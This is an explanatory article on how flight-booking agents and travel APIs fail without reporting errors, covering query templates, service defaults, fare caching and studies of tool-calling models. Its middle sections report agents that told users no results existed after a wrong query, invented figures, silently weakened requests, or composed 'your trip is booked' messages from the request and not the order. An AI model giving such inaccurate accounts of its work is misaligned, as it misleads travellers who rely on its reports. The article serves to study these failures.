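# How automated flight-booking agents fail without reporting an error

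## How does a request in words become a flight search?

An automated flight-booking agent is a program that takes a traveller's request in ordinary language, searches an outside service for matching flights, and can book and pay for one. Such agents are now coming onto the market. Booking.com introduced one, Lola, in September 2026; it can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent (2026) in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*. On 12 November 2026 four companies, including Mastercard and the airline-sales network Travelport, announced that an agent had found, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. This was a demonstration, not a public launch, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), and the companies did not disclose the airline or the price. United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking for its customers (Stoltz,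 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*).

A flight-booking agent holds almost none of the information it works with. It relies on a chain of other companies' programs, and can only tell whether a step worked from what those programs send back. Sometimes they send back an error, and the agent can stop or try again. Silent failures are harder to handle. In a silent failure, a wrong or unusable result arrives with a success signal, so nothing triggers the later steps to stop. The signal may be a status code, a list of flights, a booking reference or a reassuring message on the traveller's screen.

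### From a sentence to a query

Consider a traveller who types: "Two of us from Birmingham to San Jose on 3/4, back the Sunday after, under 600, non-stop if possible."

The agent first extracts the slots, the named values a search needs: origin, destination, departure date, return date, number of adults, price limit, and whether a connection is acceptable. Suppose this traveller lives in Birmingham, England, and wants to spend about a week in San Jose, California, in the spring of 2027. They write the day before the month, so 3/4 means 3 April, a Saturday, and "the Sunday after" means 11 April, not 4 April. The price limit of 600 is in pounds per person. Almost none of this is in the request, so the agent has to get it from the traveller's account or earlier conversation, ask for it, or guess.

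Flight-search services generally take three-letter codes instead of names. The codes come from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and cover single airports (LHR for Heathrow) and whole cities (LON for London). Places with the same name have different codes, such as BHX for Birmingham in England and BHM for Birmingham in Alabama. An agent can get the code by sending the name to a lookup service. Amadeus' *Flights*, a developers' guide from one of the largest travel-technology companies, describes a lookup that returns matching airports and cities in order of yearly passenger volume, with an optional country filter. That order suits a drop-down menu, where a person picks the right result, but an agent that takes the first result gets the busiest match, which may be on the wrong continent.

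With every slot filled, the agent puts the values into a query template, a fixed pattern that the service's API can process. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another company's system.) Under the specification for Amadeus' *Flight Offers Search*, version 2.2.0, the finished query looks like this:

```
GET /v2/shopping/flight-offers
    ?originLocationCode=BHX
    &destinationLocationCode=SJC
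    &departureDate=2027-04-03
    &returnDate=2027-04-11
    &adults=2
    &nonStop=true
    &currencyCode=GBP
    &maxPrice=600
```

Nobody can send this query any more, so it is included only as a documented example. Amadeus offered the search through its Self-Service portal for developers. PhocusWire reported that the company planned to disable all the portal's keys and close it on 17 July 2026. Amadeus archived its public code for those developers on the same day and marked it as deprecated. PhocusWire confirmed the shutdown some weeks later, in a report on Amadeus's new work with Anthropic to bring its content into AI coding tools. Amadeus has kept the Enterprise version open for contract customers.

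The specification is a schema, a machine-readable description of an API's parameters that software can check a request against. A location must be three capital letters, the number of adults must be between 1 and 9, and the optional cabin class has an enumeration, a list of allowed values (economy, premium economy, business, first). If the agent had sent the word "Birmingham" as the origin, it would have broken the three-letter rule, and the specification provides an error reply titled "INVALID FORMAT" for such mistakes. BHM would pass, and so would a query with no return date, since that parameter is optional and the service searches only for one-way trips without it.

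Two of the traveller's phrases fit the template badly. The price limit applies per traveller, so if the 600 had been for both of them, the query should have used 300, and 600 would have let through trips costing up to twice the budget. "Non-stop if possible" has no equivalent, because the parameter takes only true, which hides every flight with a stop, or false, which expresses no preference. A careful agent could search first with true and then with false, but nothing in the template prompts it to.

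Another service divides the same trip differently. Duffel, a company that gives travel sellers access to many airlines through one API, still publishes a working specification, Duffel's *Offer Requests*. There a return trip consists of two "slices", and the travellers form a list:

```
{"data": {
  "slices": [
    {"origin": "BHX", "destination": "SJC",
     "departure_date": "2027-04-03"},
    {"origin": "SJC", "destination": "BHX",
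     "departure_date": "2027-04-11"}
  ],
  "passengers": [{"type": "adult"}, {"type": "adult"}],
  "max_connections": 0
}}
```

This request leaves out the 600-pound limit because it has no parameter for a maximum price. The agent must apply the limit itself once the prices come back, and since Duffel prices the whole party together, it must compare the total with 1,200 pounds. If the agent leaves out the non-stop setting, Duffel defaults to flights with at most one connection per slice, whereas Amadeus applied no such filter by default. A developer who moves an agent from one service to the other and keeps the old assumptions will get valid queries for a slightly different trip.

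### Who answers

A flight search needs data from more than one database. Seat availability comes from the airline's reservation system. Most of the prices intermediaries use start at ATPCO, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collects fares and their conditions from more than 440 airlines and distributes them to the systems that calculate ticket prices. It stores some 446 million active fares and handles about 18 million changes on an average day.

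Global distribution systems, such as Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport, connect airlines with sellers. They carry schedules, fares and bookings between the two but have no seats of their own. When an agency requests a reservation, the distribution system routes the request to the airline's system and keeps a mirror copy of the booking. Airlines can also send sellers offers through a newer standard, New Distribution Capability, and the November demonstration used offers of that type. Aggregators such as Duffel send one search to multiple airlines and merge the results. Online agencies such as Expedia sell to the public through these services. A booking agent may connect at any of these levels, and it often has no direct view of the levels below.

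Each level of the search can leave out flights. Amadeus's Self-Service search covered more than 500 airlines but not low-cost carriers, American Airlines, Delta or British Airways, according to its guide for developers. Duffel waits 20 seconds by default for each airline and leaves out any whose search has not finished. "The cheapest flight" in an agent's reply therefore means the cheapest among the airlines that the service covers and that answered in time. A reply may also cover only part of the trip. A seller who uses the interface in Travelport's *Flights Search Guide* can request the entire itinerary or only its first leg, and requesting only the first leg means searching again for the flight home.

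### From offer to ticket

The search returns a list of offers. An offer is a specific itinerary at a specific price, valid for a limited time. Amadeus returned up to 250 offers for one query. Each offer lists its flights, called "segments", and usually some conditions, such as the last date for issuing a ticket. A round trip with one change of planes in each direction has four segments. The agent filters and ranks the offers, then shows the traveller a few or picks one.

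Before booking, the agent reprices the chosen offer by asking the seller to confirm its price and availability. The search result may be out of date because seats sell and fares change while the traveller decides, and because some services use stored prices for the first search. Duffel's *Getting Started with Flights* tells developers to fetch the offer again as soon as the customer has picked it, before asking for passenger details and payment, because offers go stale "fairly quickly" and can no longer be booked.

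If the offer still stands, the agent sends the passengers' names and payment details, and the service creates an order. The airline's system now has a booking with a reference, usually six letters and digits, that the traveller can type into the airline's website. A traveller can have a genuine booking reference without having a ticket, which is a separate document with its own number. Amadeus' guide defines a ticket as confirmation that the seller has received payment, that the reservation is on record and that the customer has the right to fly. In the interface described in Duffel's *Orders*, an order can be "instant" or "hold", and a hold order reserves the seats before payment is made. Amadeus' guide adds that only accredited parties can issue tickets for IATA member airlines. An agency without accreditation hands the booking to a consolidator, a wholesaler that issues the ticket on its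 behalf.

### Who fills in the slots

Before language models, developers typically wrote the slots, and the phrases that could fill them, by hand. One example is RoomLine, a telephone system at Carnegie Mellon University that reserved conference rooms. *Error Handling in the RavenClaw Dialog Management Framework* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) shows its plan as a tree: one branch asked for the date, start time and end time, the next ran the database query, and another discussed the results with the caller. RoomLine's grammar included "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation", and the system could not handle a request for "Monday or Tuesday". It replied using templates, which were fixed sentence patterns with gaps for the values.

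Today a language model does most of this. The developer gives it a tool's name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema of the tool's parameters. The model reads the traveller's message and writes the tool call, including the parameter values, and ordinary code sends the call to the service. Such a system can easily handle "Erase my reservation". But RoomLine's narrow grammar had the side benefit that an unfamiliar phrase often stopped the process. A language model can nearly always write some well-formed call. It can ask the traveller a question first, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to.

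The tool description limits what the model can pass on. LangChain, a software library for building programs around language models, published a flight-search tool for the Amadeus service that took an origin, a destination, an earliest and a latest departure time, and a page number. The Birmingham request would need a second call for the return flight. Neither call could include the price limit, the non-stop preference or the second traveller, even if the model understood "two of us" perfectly.

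Some agents skip the API and use a website through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. The website's code then builds the query. The agent needs no contract with a distribution network, but it has no schema to check its values against, and it has to judge from the page whether the site used the date the agent typed.

### Errors that a system can and cannot detect

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, distinguish two ways a spoken dialogue system can fail to understand its user. In a non-understanding, the system gets no interpretation of what the person said. In a misunderstanding, it gets a wrong one. The system can always detect a non-understanding and ask the person to repeat or rephrase. Without a check, it can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a correct interpretation, so it acts on the wrong value.

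They also measured what each kind costs. Forty-six people made 449 calls to RoomLine, and the system failed to understand 17.0 percent of their turns and misunderstood 13.5 percent. From the calls in which the system chose its recovery strategies at random, they fitted a model of the chance that a caller completed the task:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = 5.28 - 7.41\,F_{\text{non}} - 16.62\,F_{\text{mis}}$$

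Here $F_{\text{non}}$ and $F_{\text{mis}}$ are the shares of turns in a call that were non-understandings and misunderstandings. The coefficient on $F_{\text{mis}}$ is 2.24 times the one on $F_{\text{non}}$. The formula gives a call with 30 percent non-understandings and no misunderstandings about a 96 percent chance of success, but a call with 30 percent misunderstandings and no non-understandings only about 57 percent.

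The ratio itself probably does not apply to a booking agent in 2026. RoomLine got about a quarter of all words wrong, and speech recognition caused 77 percent of its misunderstandings, but a typed request does not need speech recognition. Callers could also hear the system's replies and object. An agent that books on its own gives the traveller fewer chances to object, and a wrong ticket costs more than a wrong meeting room.

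The distinction does carry over, to the services as well as the agent. Duffel's API returns a typed error with a readable explanation when, for instance, a program tries to create an order from an expired offer. This corresponds to a non-understanding, and an agent can handle it. An empty list of flights is less clear. Duffel's *Test your integration* gives developers a route that never returns any offers, from Providence to Praia in Cape Verde, so that they can practise handling a search that works but finds nothing. An agent that receives an empty list for Birmingham to San Jose cannot tell from the list alone whether no flight exists or the query was wrong.

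Even when the agent reads the request correctly, the search can fail silently because a service sends a misleading reply, for example after ignoring a filter. The table follows the Birmingham request through each step and gives one or two examples of problems that a success signal can hide.

| Step | Success signal | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting slots | Every slot has a value | The agent took 3/4 as 4 March |
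| Looking up places | A valid three-letter code | The code is BHM, in Alabama |
| Building the query | The query passes the schema check | The return date is missing, so the search is one-way |
| Searching | A normal reply with a list of offers | The service ignored the non-stop filter, or a slow airline is absent |
| Repricing | A confirmed price | The price is right, but for the wrong trip |
| Creating the order | A booking reference | Payment is outstanding and no ticket exists |
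| Telling the traveller | "Your trip is booked" | The agent filled the sentence from the request, not from the order |

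## Why does a query the service did not understand come back looking successful?

A flight-search service returns an error when a query breaks a rule it checks, such as the required date format. It can't compare the query with the traveller's words, because it never receives them. A well-formed query for the wrong trip therefore gets a normal reply. So does a query containing values the service can't read, if its developers chose to skip those values instead of returning an error.

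Suppose a developer follows SerpApi's *Google Flights API*, the documentation of a company that extracts results from Google Flights for other programs, and writes a template that turns the Birmingham request into this:

```
engine=google_flights
departure_id=BHX
arrival_id=SJC
outbound_date=2027-04-03
return_date=2027-04-11
stops=0
max_price=600
```

The query looks right, and the documentation allows every value in it. But the service searches for one traveller, because it defaults to one adult when the query omits the number. The price limit of 600 is presumably in US dollars, the default currency. The search also includes flights with any number of stops, because in this service's numbering 0 means "any" and 1 means non-stop. The traveller would still see real flights at real prices.

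### How each error gets through

An unfilled slot causes an obvious error only if the service requires the value. Amadeus's specification requires a departure date and includes an error titled "MANDATORY DATA MISSING" for searches that omit required data. An empty string breaks the date format. Optional values are riskier. Many templates leave out any parameter that has no value, and Amadeus's search covered only one-way trips when the return date was missing. SerpApi assumes a round trip and requires a return date for it, so the same omission breaks a documented rule there. Glama's *search flights with max stops*, a page about a flight tool for AI agents, lists two optional values for choosing a round trip, a return date and a round-trip switch that is off by default. It doesn't specify what happens if an agent supplies the date but forgets the switch.

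Swapping day and month turns 3 April into 4 March, which is also a valid date, so no format check can catch the mistake. In a 365-day year, 132 dates turn into a different valid date when swapped, and 12 stay the same. The other 221, such as 13 April, have a day number above 12, so swapping them gives a month that doesn't exist, and Amadeus has an "INVALID DATE" error for that. The more detailed form of Amadeus's search also ruled out dates in the past, so a mistaken search for 4 March could pass in December but raise an error in late March.

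Place codes can also be misunderstood. Amadeus accepted both city and airport codes, and so does Duffel, according to its *Key concepts*. SerpApi asks for an airport code or a separate kind of location identifier and doesn't mention city codes, so a template that sends it LON for London relies on undocumented behaviour. Some codes mean both a city and one of its airports. BKK, for example, means both Bangkok and Suvarnabhumi, its main airport. Amadeus's sample query asks for flights from Sydney to BKK, and all three offers in the sample reply land at Don Mueang (DMK), the city's other airport. If the agent meant Suvarnabhumi, it has sent a valid code and received flights to the wrong airport.

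The number of travellers is easily lost because many services default to one. SerpApi does, as do the tool on Glama and Scrapingdog's *Google Flights API*, another product that supplies Google Flights results. Amadeus's specification marks the number of adults as required but also gives it a default of 1. Duffel requires a list of passengers, but a developer who copies a sample request with one adult satisfies that rule. The reply then gives one person's fare, possibly on a flight with one seat left. An agent could notice the mistake from the reply, since Amadeus's offers included a price for each traveller and the number of bookable seats.

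A service can misapply the price limit in two ways. A service that applies it per traveller, as Amadeus did, can return trips that cost up to twice a budget meant for two. If the 600 is per person and the service treats it as a total, the results exclude every trip above 300 each, and the agent may conclude that no affordable flight exists. SerpApi describes its parameter as the "maximum ticket price" and doesn't specify whether that is per person or in total.

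Most of these services accept a query without the non-stop filter, and each falls back on its own default. A query that includes the filter can still go wrong, because 0 means different things in different services. Scrapingdog describes `stops` as the maximum number of stops, yet 0 means any number, as it does at SerpApi. The tool on Glama also requires a maximum number of stops, but there 0 means non-stop. Checking the value against a list of allowed values would not catch a mistaken 0, because 0 is on the list. SearchApi's *Google Flights API Documentation* avoids this confusion by using the words `any`, `nonstop` and `one_stop_or_fewer`. At Duffel, setting `max_connections` to 0 returns journeys with a single segment, but a segment can have its own list of stops, so a plane that lands on the way and continues under the same flight number could pass as non-stop.

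Some services document that they ignore certain input. Duffel lets a developer choose how long to wait for each airline, between 2 and 60 seconds, and ignores any value outside that range. A developer who asks for 90 seconds to include the slowest airlines gets the default of 20 and may lose those airlines. At SerpApi, once a query includes the token that identifies a chosen flight, dates and filters no longer affect the result, so an agent that corrects the date at that point still gets booking options for the old one. A successful Amadeus reply could also carry a list of warnings next to the offers, which an agent that reads only the offers would miss.

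Finally, a parameter's name can change when a service releases a new version or a developer changes supplier, as many had to when Amadeus closed its self-service portal in July 2026. The migration guide from Ignav, a competing vendor, *Amadeus Self-Service Shutdown (July 2026)*, replaces Amadeus's single flight search with separate addresses for one-way and round trips. A developer who moves to Duffel instead must replace `nonStop` with `max_connections`. If the developer leaves the old name on a required parameter, the new service should report that something is missing. If the parameter is optional, the service may reject the unknown name, or ignore it and apply its own default. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent an undeclared parameter to five services through the same gateway. One rejected it, and four returned normal results as if it weren't there.

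### Replies built from the request

A wrong result can still be plain to see in the data and then vanish when the agent reports it. Consider this response template:

```
I found {number} non-stop flights from {origin} to {destination}
on {date} for {travellers} people, from £{price}.
```

Suppose the agent takes only the number of flights and the price from the service's reply, and fills in the rest of its message from the slots it extracted at the start. After the faulty query above, the traveller might read, "I found 14 non-stop flights from Birmingham to San Jose on 3 April for 2 people, from £540." The flights have stops, and the price is in dollars for one person, but the traveller can't tell because the message repeats the details they asked for.

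Replies often include a copy of the request, which is easy to mistake for a description of the flights found. SerpApi puts a copy of the search parameters in each reply and labels every result with a trip type, which it says reflects the request. For a round trip, the first reply contains only the outbound flights, and the agent must send a second query to get the return flights. A template that prints the label "Round trip" at this stage describes a return journey that the agent hasn't looked up. Duffel also returns the requested cabin, dates and passengers beside the offers, but the cabin on sale appears deeper in the reply, in an entry for each passenger on each flight.

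A safer template takes every detail from the offer itself: the first departure airport, the last arrival airport, the dates, the number of segments and stops, and the travellers included in the price. The same risk exists when a language model writes the message without a fixed template, because its input includes both the request and the offer and it can copy from either.

### Testing services with slightly wrong values

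In September 2026, Li and colleagues investigated whether a developer can tell in advance which services will answer a bad query without reporting an error. Their first example is a service that searches for people by job and company size. Its code for vice presidents is `vp`, and it expects a range of sizes with a comma in the middle. A search for `vp` and "51,200" found 28,417 people, but a search for `vice_president` and "51,200" found none. This is called a silent empty, where the service doesn't recognise a value and returns an empty list instead of an error. When they wrote the range as "51-200", the search found 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter. This is called a silent drop, where the service ignores a filter and returns results that don't match it. All of these replies had status code 200, the web's standard signal for success.

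A silent drop is harder to notice than a silent empty, because a long list of plausible results gives nobody a reason to check. It can't be detected from a single reply, so Li and colleagues make three calls. Call A filters by a value they know to be valid, call B uses a slightly altered value, and call C leaves the filter out. They then compare how many results each call returns and which five come first.

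The method could test a non-stop filter on a route with both non-stop and connecting flights, such as London to San Francisco. In this example, an imaginary service accepts `nonstop` as the valid value. Call C returns 180 offers, and call A returns 24. Call B sends `non-stop`, with a hyphen.

| Reply to call B | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| The same 24 offers as call A | The service understood the variant |
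| No offers | Silent empty |
| The same 180 offers as call C | Silent drop |
| 61 offers, matching neither A nor C | Silent coercion |

In a silent coercion, the service interprets the value differently than the agent intended. The imaginary service might have taken `non-stop` to mean "one stop or fewer". The Bangkok search is similar if the agent used BKK to mean the airport and the service read it as the city.

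To rule out false alarms, Li and colleagues repeated every base call. At five services the second result didn't match the first, so they excluded 37 altered calls to those services, including 17 they had first counted as silent coercions. They also excluded 42 of the 135 parameters because even the valid value didn't change the results, as when a non-stop filter is applied to a route with only non-stop flights. Some of those services may ignore the parameter whatever its value, so the study probably undercounts silent drops. The researchers excluded another 22 parameters because the service rejected the value they had thought was valid. That left 219 altered calls, covering 71 parameters and 27 vendors.

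Whether a bad value produced an error depended on where the vendor had written down the rule. When the rule was in the schema, where software can check it, a bad value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, the call failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. In the remaining 47 calls, the service interpreted the altered value correctly.

All the calls went through Monid, a gateway that gives customers access to many vendors' services and checks each query against the schema before passing it on. Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors, and those queries never reached the vendor. Li and colleagues think this explains their result, since a validator can only enforce rules that it can read. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also makes the perfect score of 111 out of 111 close to true by definition. We learn little from it about what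 vendors do when a query breaks their own schema and no gateway checks it first. The 44 out of 61 is more informative, because those queries did reach the vendors.

Some errors were also more helpful than others. Every rejection from the gateway named the faulty parameter and listed the allowed values. All 14 rejections from vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent would have to guess what to fix. Amadeus's error format was better because it could include the parameter's name and an example of a correct value, such as CDG for an airport.

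Li and colleagues also ran a program over 2,501 public API specifications, containing 721,320 parameters, to see how often rules are missing from schemas. Only 7.5 percent of the parameters had an enumeration, and 15.2 percent had any constraint that software could check. Some 29.4 percent had no description either. In 40.1 percent of the specifications, the program found at least one rule that appeared in the text but not in the schema.

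Some of the 85 percent of parameters without a checkable constraint are harmless, because a field such as a passenger's surname has no list of correct values. The narrower problem, a fixed set of values listed only in prose, affected 0.3 percent of parameters in the public specifications and 2.4 percent of those on Monid. Li and colleagues suggest that developers often generate public specifications from source code, enumerations included, whereas people write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, tools made specially for agents may have this problem more often than others.

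### What agents did with the replies

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models from eight families access to these services and tasks in ordinary English, such as finding engineers at US companies. One parameter took a department, and its description, "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms. On tasks that needed another term, the models failed all 88 attempts. They sent reasonable words like `engineering`, and the service returned nothing.

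The models did far better when a parameter's description spelled out the vendor's vocabulary, so they can use unfamiliar terms if they are shown them. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, they sent the vendor's term, `valid`, all 23 times. Across two parameters with fuller descriptions, they failed 9 times out of 178.

The failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89 when the researchers put the list of departments into the schema as an enumeration. An enumeration gives the model the allowed values before it writes the query and lets a validator reject any others. Validation still matters because 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside the list.

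But zero silent failures doesn't mean that every answer was correct. The accepted departments that the researchers found include `it`, `product` and `research`, but not `engineering`. An agent searching for engineers that sees only those options has to pick something close. It then gets a full list of people, some of whom may not be engineers.

The study calls this kind of failure semantic downgrade. The agent weakens the request to the nearest thing the documented options can express. In the clearest case, the documentation for a car-listing service gave the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts, and the service returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The three-call comparison can't detect this, because the query is valid and the results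 match it. Someone has to compare the results with the original request. Adding `cpo` to an enumeration removed the failure, so the remedy works when the list contains what the user wants. The flight APIs above have no option for "non-stop if possible", so an agent may turn it into a strict filter or drop it.

The models also differed in how many optional fields they filled in. When shown all twenty of a service's parameters, two models supplied a value for the page marker in every call, although only the service can generate one, while five others never did. One model filled every field it was shown with an asterisk. The average call contained 5.4 parameters when the task needed 3. Flight APIs have many optional filters for airlines, times, bags and layovers, so a model that fills in unnecessary fields could narrow a search in ways the traveller never requested.

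To find out what users would be told, Li and colleagues had the models read the replies and write an answer, with the option to try again first. In 94 of 192 runs, the final reply was empty because the query used the wrong vocabulary. In 41 percent of those 94 runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28 percent it did so without any hedge. One answer read, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12 percent, the model made up a figure. A majority of the answers included some caution, such as a note that the filter might be wrong.

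Caution didn't help the models recover, though. They tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs and never found the right one. They went from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", when the accepted term was `it`. One model dropped the filter, received 42,619,384 unfiltered results, and then went back to guessing. A flight agent that retried without its non-stop filter and then presented the results as non-stop would itself be silently dropping the filter.

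False absence may be a bigger problem in flight search than in these tests. Anyone would notice the error in a claim that the United States has no engineers, but a traveller has little reason to question "There are no flights from Birmingham to San Jose on 3 April."

### How much of this applies to flights?

Li and colleagues tested read-only calls costing two cents or less through a gateway that offers web search, data about people and companies, social and commercial data, and similar services. They did not single out flight search. They disclose that they work for or with the company that runs the gateway. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors behind the gateway and do not favor the gateway itself, but the finding that a validating gateway catches errors does favor it somewhat. Others can check the study cheaply, because it cost under eight dollars and they released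 their code and an identifier for every call.

The study also gives good reason to expect less trouble with flights. One service had a language parameter with no documented values, and full language names returned nothing. The models never hit this problem because they all sent standard codes such as `en` and `fr` without being told to. Across two further vendors, including this one, 355 tool calls produced no silent empty results. Flight search relies heavily on similar public standards, including IATA codes for airports and airlines and international formats for dates and currencies, so a model is unlikely to invent a code for an airport such as Heathrow.

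Flight specifications can also be unusually strict. By the study's definition, 13 of the 14 parameters in Amadeus's simple flight search carry a machine-checkable constraint, compared with 15.2 percent of parameters overall. The fourteenth, `nonStop`, can only be true or false. The more detailed form of the same search is looser. Its location codes have no required pattern, and the rule that the maximum number of connections "can be 0, 1 or 2" appears only in the text. A validator using that schema would accept "Birmingham" as an origin or a limit of 5 connections, though the service itself might still reject them.

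Flight search most resembles the services in the study in its cabin names and stop filters, because every vendor uses different values for them. First class is `FIRST` at Amadeus, `first` at Duffel, `first_class` at SearchApi and 4 at SerpApi. All four publish their lists of values. The tool on Glama describes its seat type only as "Fare class", with a default of `economy`, which is very close to the kind of description that all twelve models failed on. An agent searching for premium economy with that tool has to guess whether the name takes an underscore, a hyphen or a space.

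Duffel's *Following Search Best Practices* explains that the service passes the cabin filter on to each airline. Duffel can check that the value is on its published list, but whether the results respect the filter also depends on the airlines' systems.

Repeating the three-call test on flights would take extra care. Fares and seat availability change between calls, and these changes can look like silent coercion. Amadeus also returned at most 250 offers, so on a busy route a filtered and an unfiltered search could both return 250. The only way to distinguish them would then be to compare their first five results.

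From this evidence, I think flight searches should rarely return empty results without an error because of an unknown airport code or date format. Ignored filters, misleading defaults and valid codes with the wrong meaning remain plausible causes of unreported failures. Restricting a field to a fixed list of values helps with cabin class, but it doesn't catch an agent that enters BHM (Birmingham, Alabama) instead of BHX (Birmingham, England), because both codes are valid.

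### When tools and parameters change their names

Renaming a tool or its arguments can cause errors even when the agent has the new documentation. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a preprint dated 2 December, took about 1,000 requests from two existing benchmarks and changed the definition of the tool each one needed. The model always had the current definition, and a correct call was always possible. In one example, `book_flight` becomes `trip_reservation`. In another version, the tool keeps its name but its arguments change: `destination` becomes `target_city`, `departure_date` becomes `depart_ref`, and `passenger_count` becomes `pax_count`.

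The table gives the error rates, in percent, for four recent models.

| Model | Original definition | Tool renamed | Arguments renamed | Name, description and arguments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 22.6 | 34.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 20.2 | 28.4 |

The figures for the original definition and the renamed tool count only calls to a wrong or non-existent tool. The other two columns also count wrong arguments, so they aren't directly comparable with the baseline. Argument errors can be compared directly for two smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool, it made argument errors in 12.4 percent of calls with the original definition and 26.8 percent with renamed arguments. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the rate rose from 11.6 to 28.4 percent.

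A model may call a tool that isn't on its list out of habit. When Qi and colleagues asked models to write tool calls without showing them any tools, the models kept producing the same names. The stronger this habit was for a request, the more often the model failed when the real tool had a different name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 18.3 percent in the fifth of requests with the weakest habit to 79.0 percent in the fifth with the strongest. When the real name matched the habitual one, the error rate stayed around 5 or 6 percent however strong the habit was.

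Qi and colleagues scored the text of the calls without booking anything, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail silently. A call to a tool that no longer exists normally fails with an error, and so does a call that lacks a required argument, if something checks it. All four arguments of `book_flight` are required, so a validator should catch an old name there. The danger is greater when an agent uses an old name for an optional filter and the service ignores names it doesn't know, as four of the five services did in the small test by Li and colleagues. The four recent models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and an agent that reasons before each call might do better.

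Existing fixes mostly shift errors from the original tool definitions to altered ones. Qi and colleagues tested five methods that train or adjust a model to make fewer tool errors. The methods cut the error rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points on the definitions they were tuned for, but added a total of 13.5 points across the five altered versions. No method brought the overall average below that of the untreated model. The researchers call this "hallucination escape". One method, Gorilla, reduced Llama's errors from 22.7 to 13.2 percent with the original definitions but raised them from 50.4 to 58.9 percent with renamed tools. It had strengthened the behavior that caused the errors. A developer who tests such a fix only on the current version of a flight API would see an improvement, but could lose it at the next update.

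A sixth method, which trains the model on altered names, did better with renamed tools and worse with reworded descriptions and similar-looking tools. The researchers' own method, EscapeGuard, looks for signs inside the model that its habit conflicts with the current definition, then increases the model's attention to that definition. It cut DeepSeek's error rate from 31.4 to 4.3 percent with renamed tools, but only from 27.8 to 20.9 percent with renamed arguments. In the two smaller models, most of the errors that remained with renamed arguments were wrong or badly structured values under correct argument names. The method needs access to the model's internal workings and must be recalibrated after each model update, so a travel company that uses a closed model through an API couldn't apply it on its own.

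## Why does an agent offer a fare or seat that is no longer for sale?

An agent can send the right query, get a correct reply and still quote a fare that is no longer for sale. Suppose it searches for Birmingham to San Jose with the right airports, dates and number of travellers, and reports a fare of £560 each. The airline was selling that fare at nine in the morning. By the time the traveller says yes, someone else has bought the last seats at £560, and the next cheapest cost £640, which is over the traveller's limit. The search raised no error, but the price was old, either because a seller answered from a stored copy or because the agent reused an earlier search.

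### Why sellers store prices

Airlines usually divide a cabin's seats into booking classes with different fares and limit how many seats they sell in each. When the cheapest class sells out, the lowest price on the flight rises to that of the next class. Seats can also come back on sale, for instance when someone cancels or a held booking expires unpaid. If only one seat is left at £560, a search for one traveller can find it, but a search for two will normally return the more expensive class for both.

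Fares also change millions of times a day across the industry, and some airlines now calculate a price for each request. Madhavan Kasthuri, an engineering head at the distribution network Sabre, told PhocusWire that sellers can't cache these offers. A dynamically priced offer is valid only briefly, and an offer personalised for one customer may be irrelevant to the next.

Travel sellers receive too many searches to check each one with the airline, so they reuse earlier replies stored in a cache. *Airlines* (2025), the magazine of the trade association IATA, reports that leading IT providers handle between 3 and 13 billion requests a day, and large comparison sites up to 100 billion. It describes caching as the only way to serve that volume in near real time, and warns that a price may "change slightly" after the customer clicks. It gives no figures for how often this happens or how large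 the changes are.

Amadeus' *Solving the challenge of ever increasing flight search volumes* criticizes caches for not accurately reflecting an airline's revenue management, the rules by which it decides how many seats to sell at each price. Amadeus was promoting an alternative to caches on the same page, but the criticism fits how booking classes work, because a stored price doesn't change when the airline closes a class.

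### How long to keep a copy

The clearest published account of the trade-off, *PriceAggregator* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), concerns hotels. It describes how Agoda, an online travel agency, fetches room prices from outside suppliers. Each supplier accepts a limited number of requests per second and ignores the rest, so the company can't send them every search. Agoda stores each price for a fixed period, called the time to live, and then deletes it.

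If a customer's search matches a stored price (a cache hit), the customer sees that price. On a miss, the customer sees no price for that hotel. If Agoda is still within the request limit, it then asks the supplier for a price, and later customers benefit. A miss can hide a hotel that has rooms, much as Duffel's time limit can hide a slow airline.

Zhang and colleagues express the expected number of bookings as a sum over all searches:

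$$K = \sum_{s} P_D(s) \times P_B(s) \times P_A(s)$$

Here $P_D$ is the chance of a cache hit, $P_B$ is the chance that a customer who sees a price tries to book, and $P_A$ is the chance that the price is still accurate when they try. In the example, a customer searches ten times and sees a price eight times. Two of those eight searches lead to a booking attempt, and one attempt succeeds. The result is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.1 bookings per search.

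Agoda can't control how often customers try to book, but the time to live affects the other two terms in opposite directions. A longer time to live produces more hits and more wrong prices. To estimate accuracy for a given time to live $T$, Zhang and colleagues look at how long past prices lasted. If the $n$ past prices in a group lasted $d_1, \dots, d_n$ minutes, then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(1, \frac{d_i}{T}\right)$$

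Suppose Agoda keeps copies of two prices for 150 minutes each, but one price lasts only 120 minutes and the other 100. The first copy is right for 80 percent of the time it is kept, and the second for about 67 percent. If booking attempts are spread evenly over the 150 minutes, the copies are right for an average of about 73 percent of attempts.

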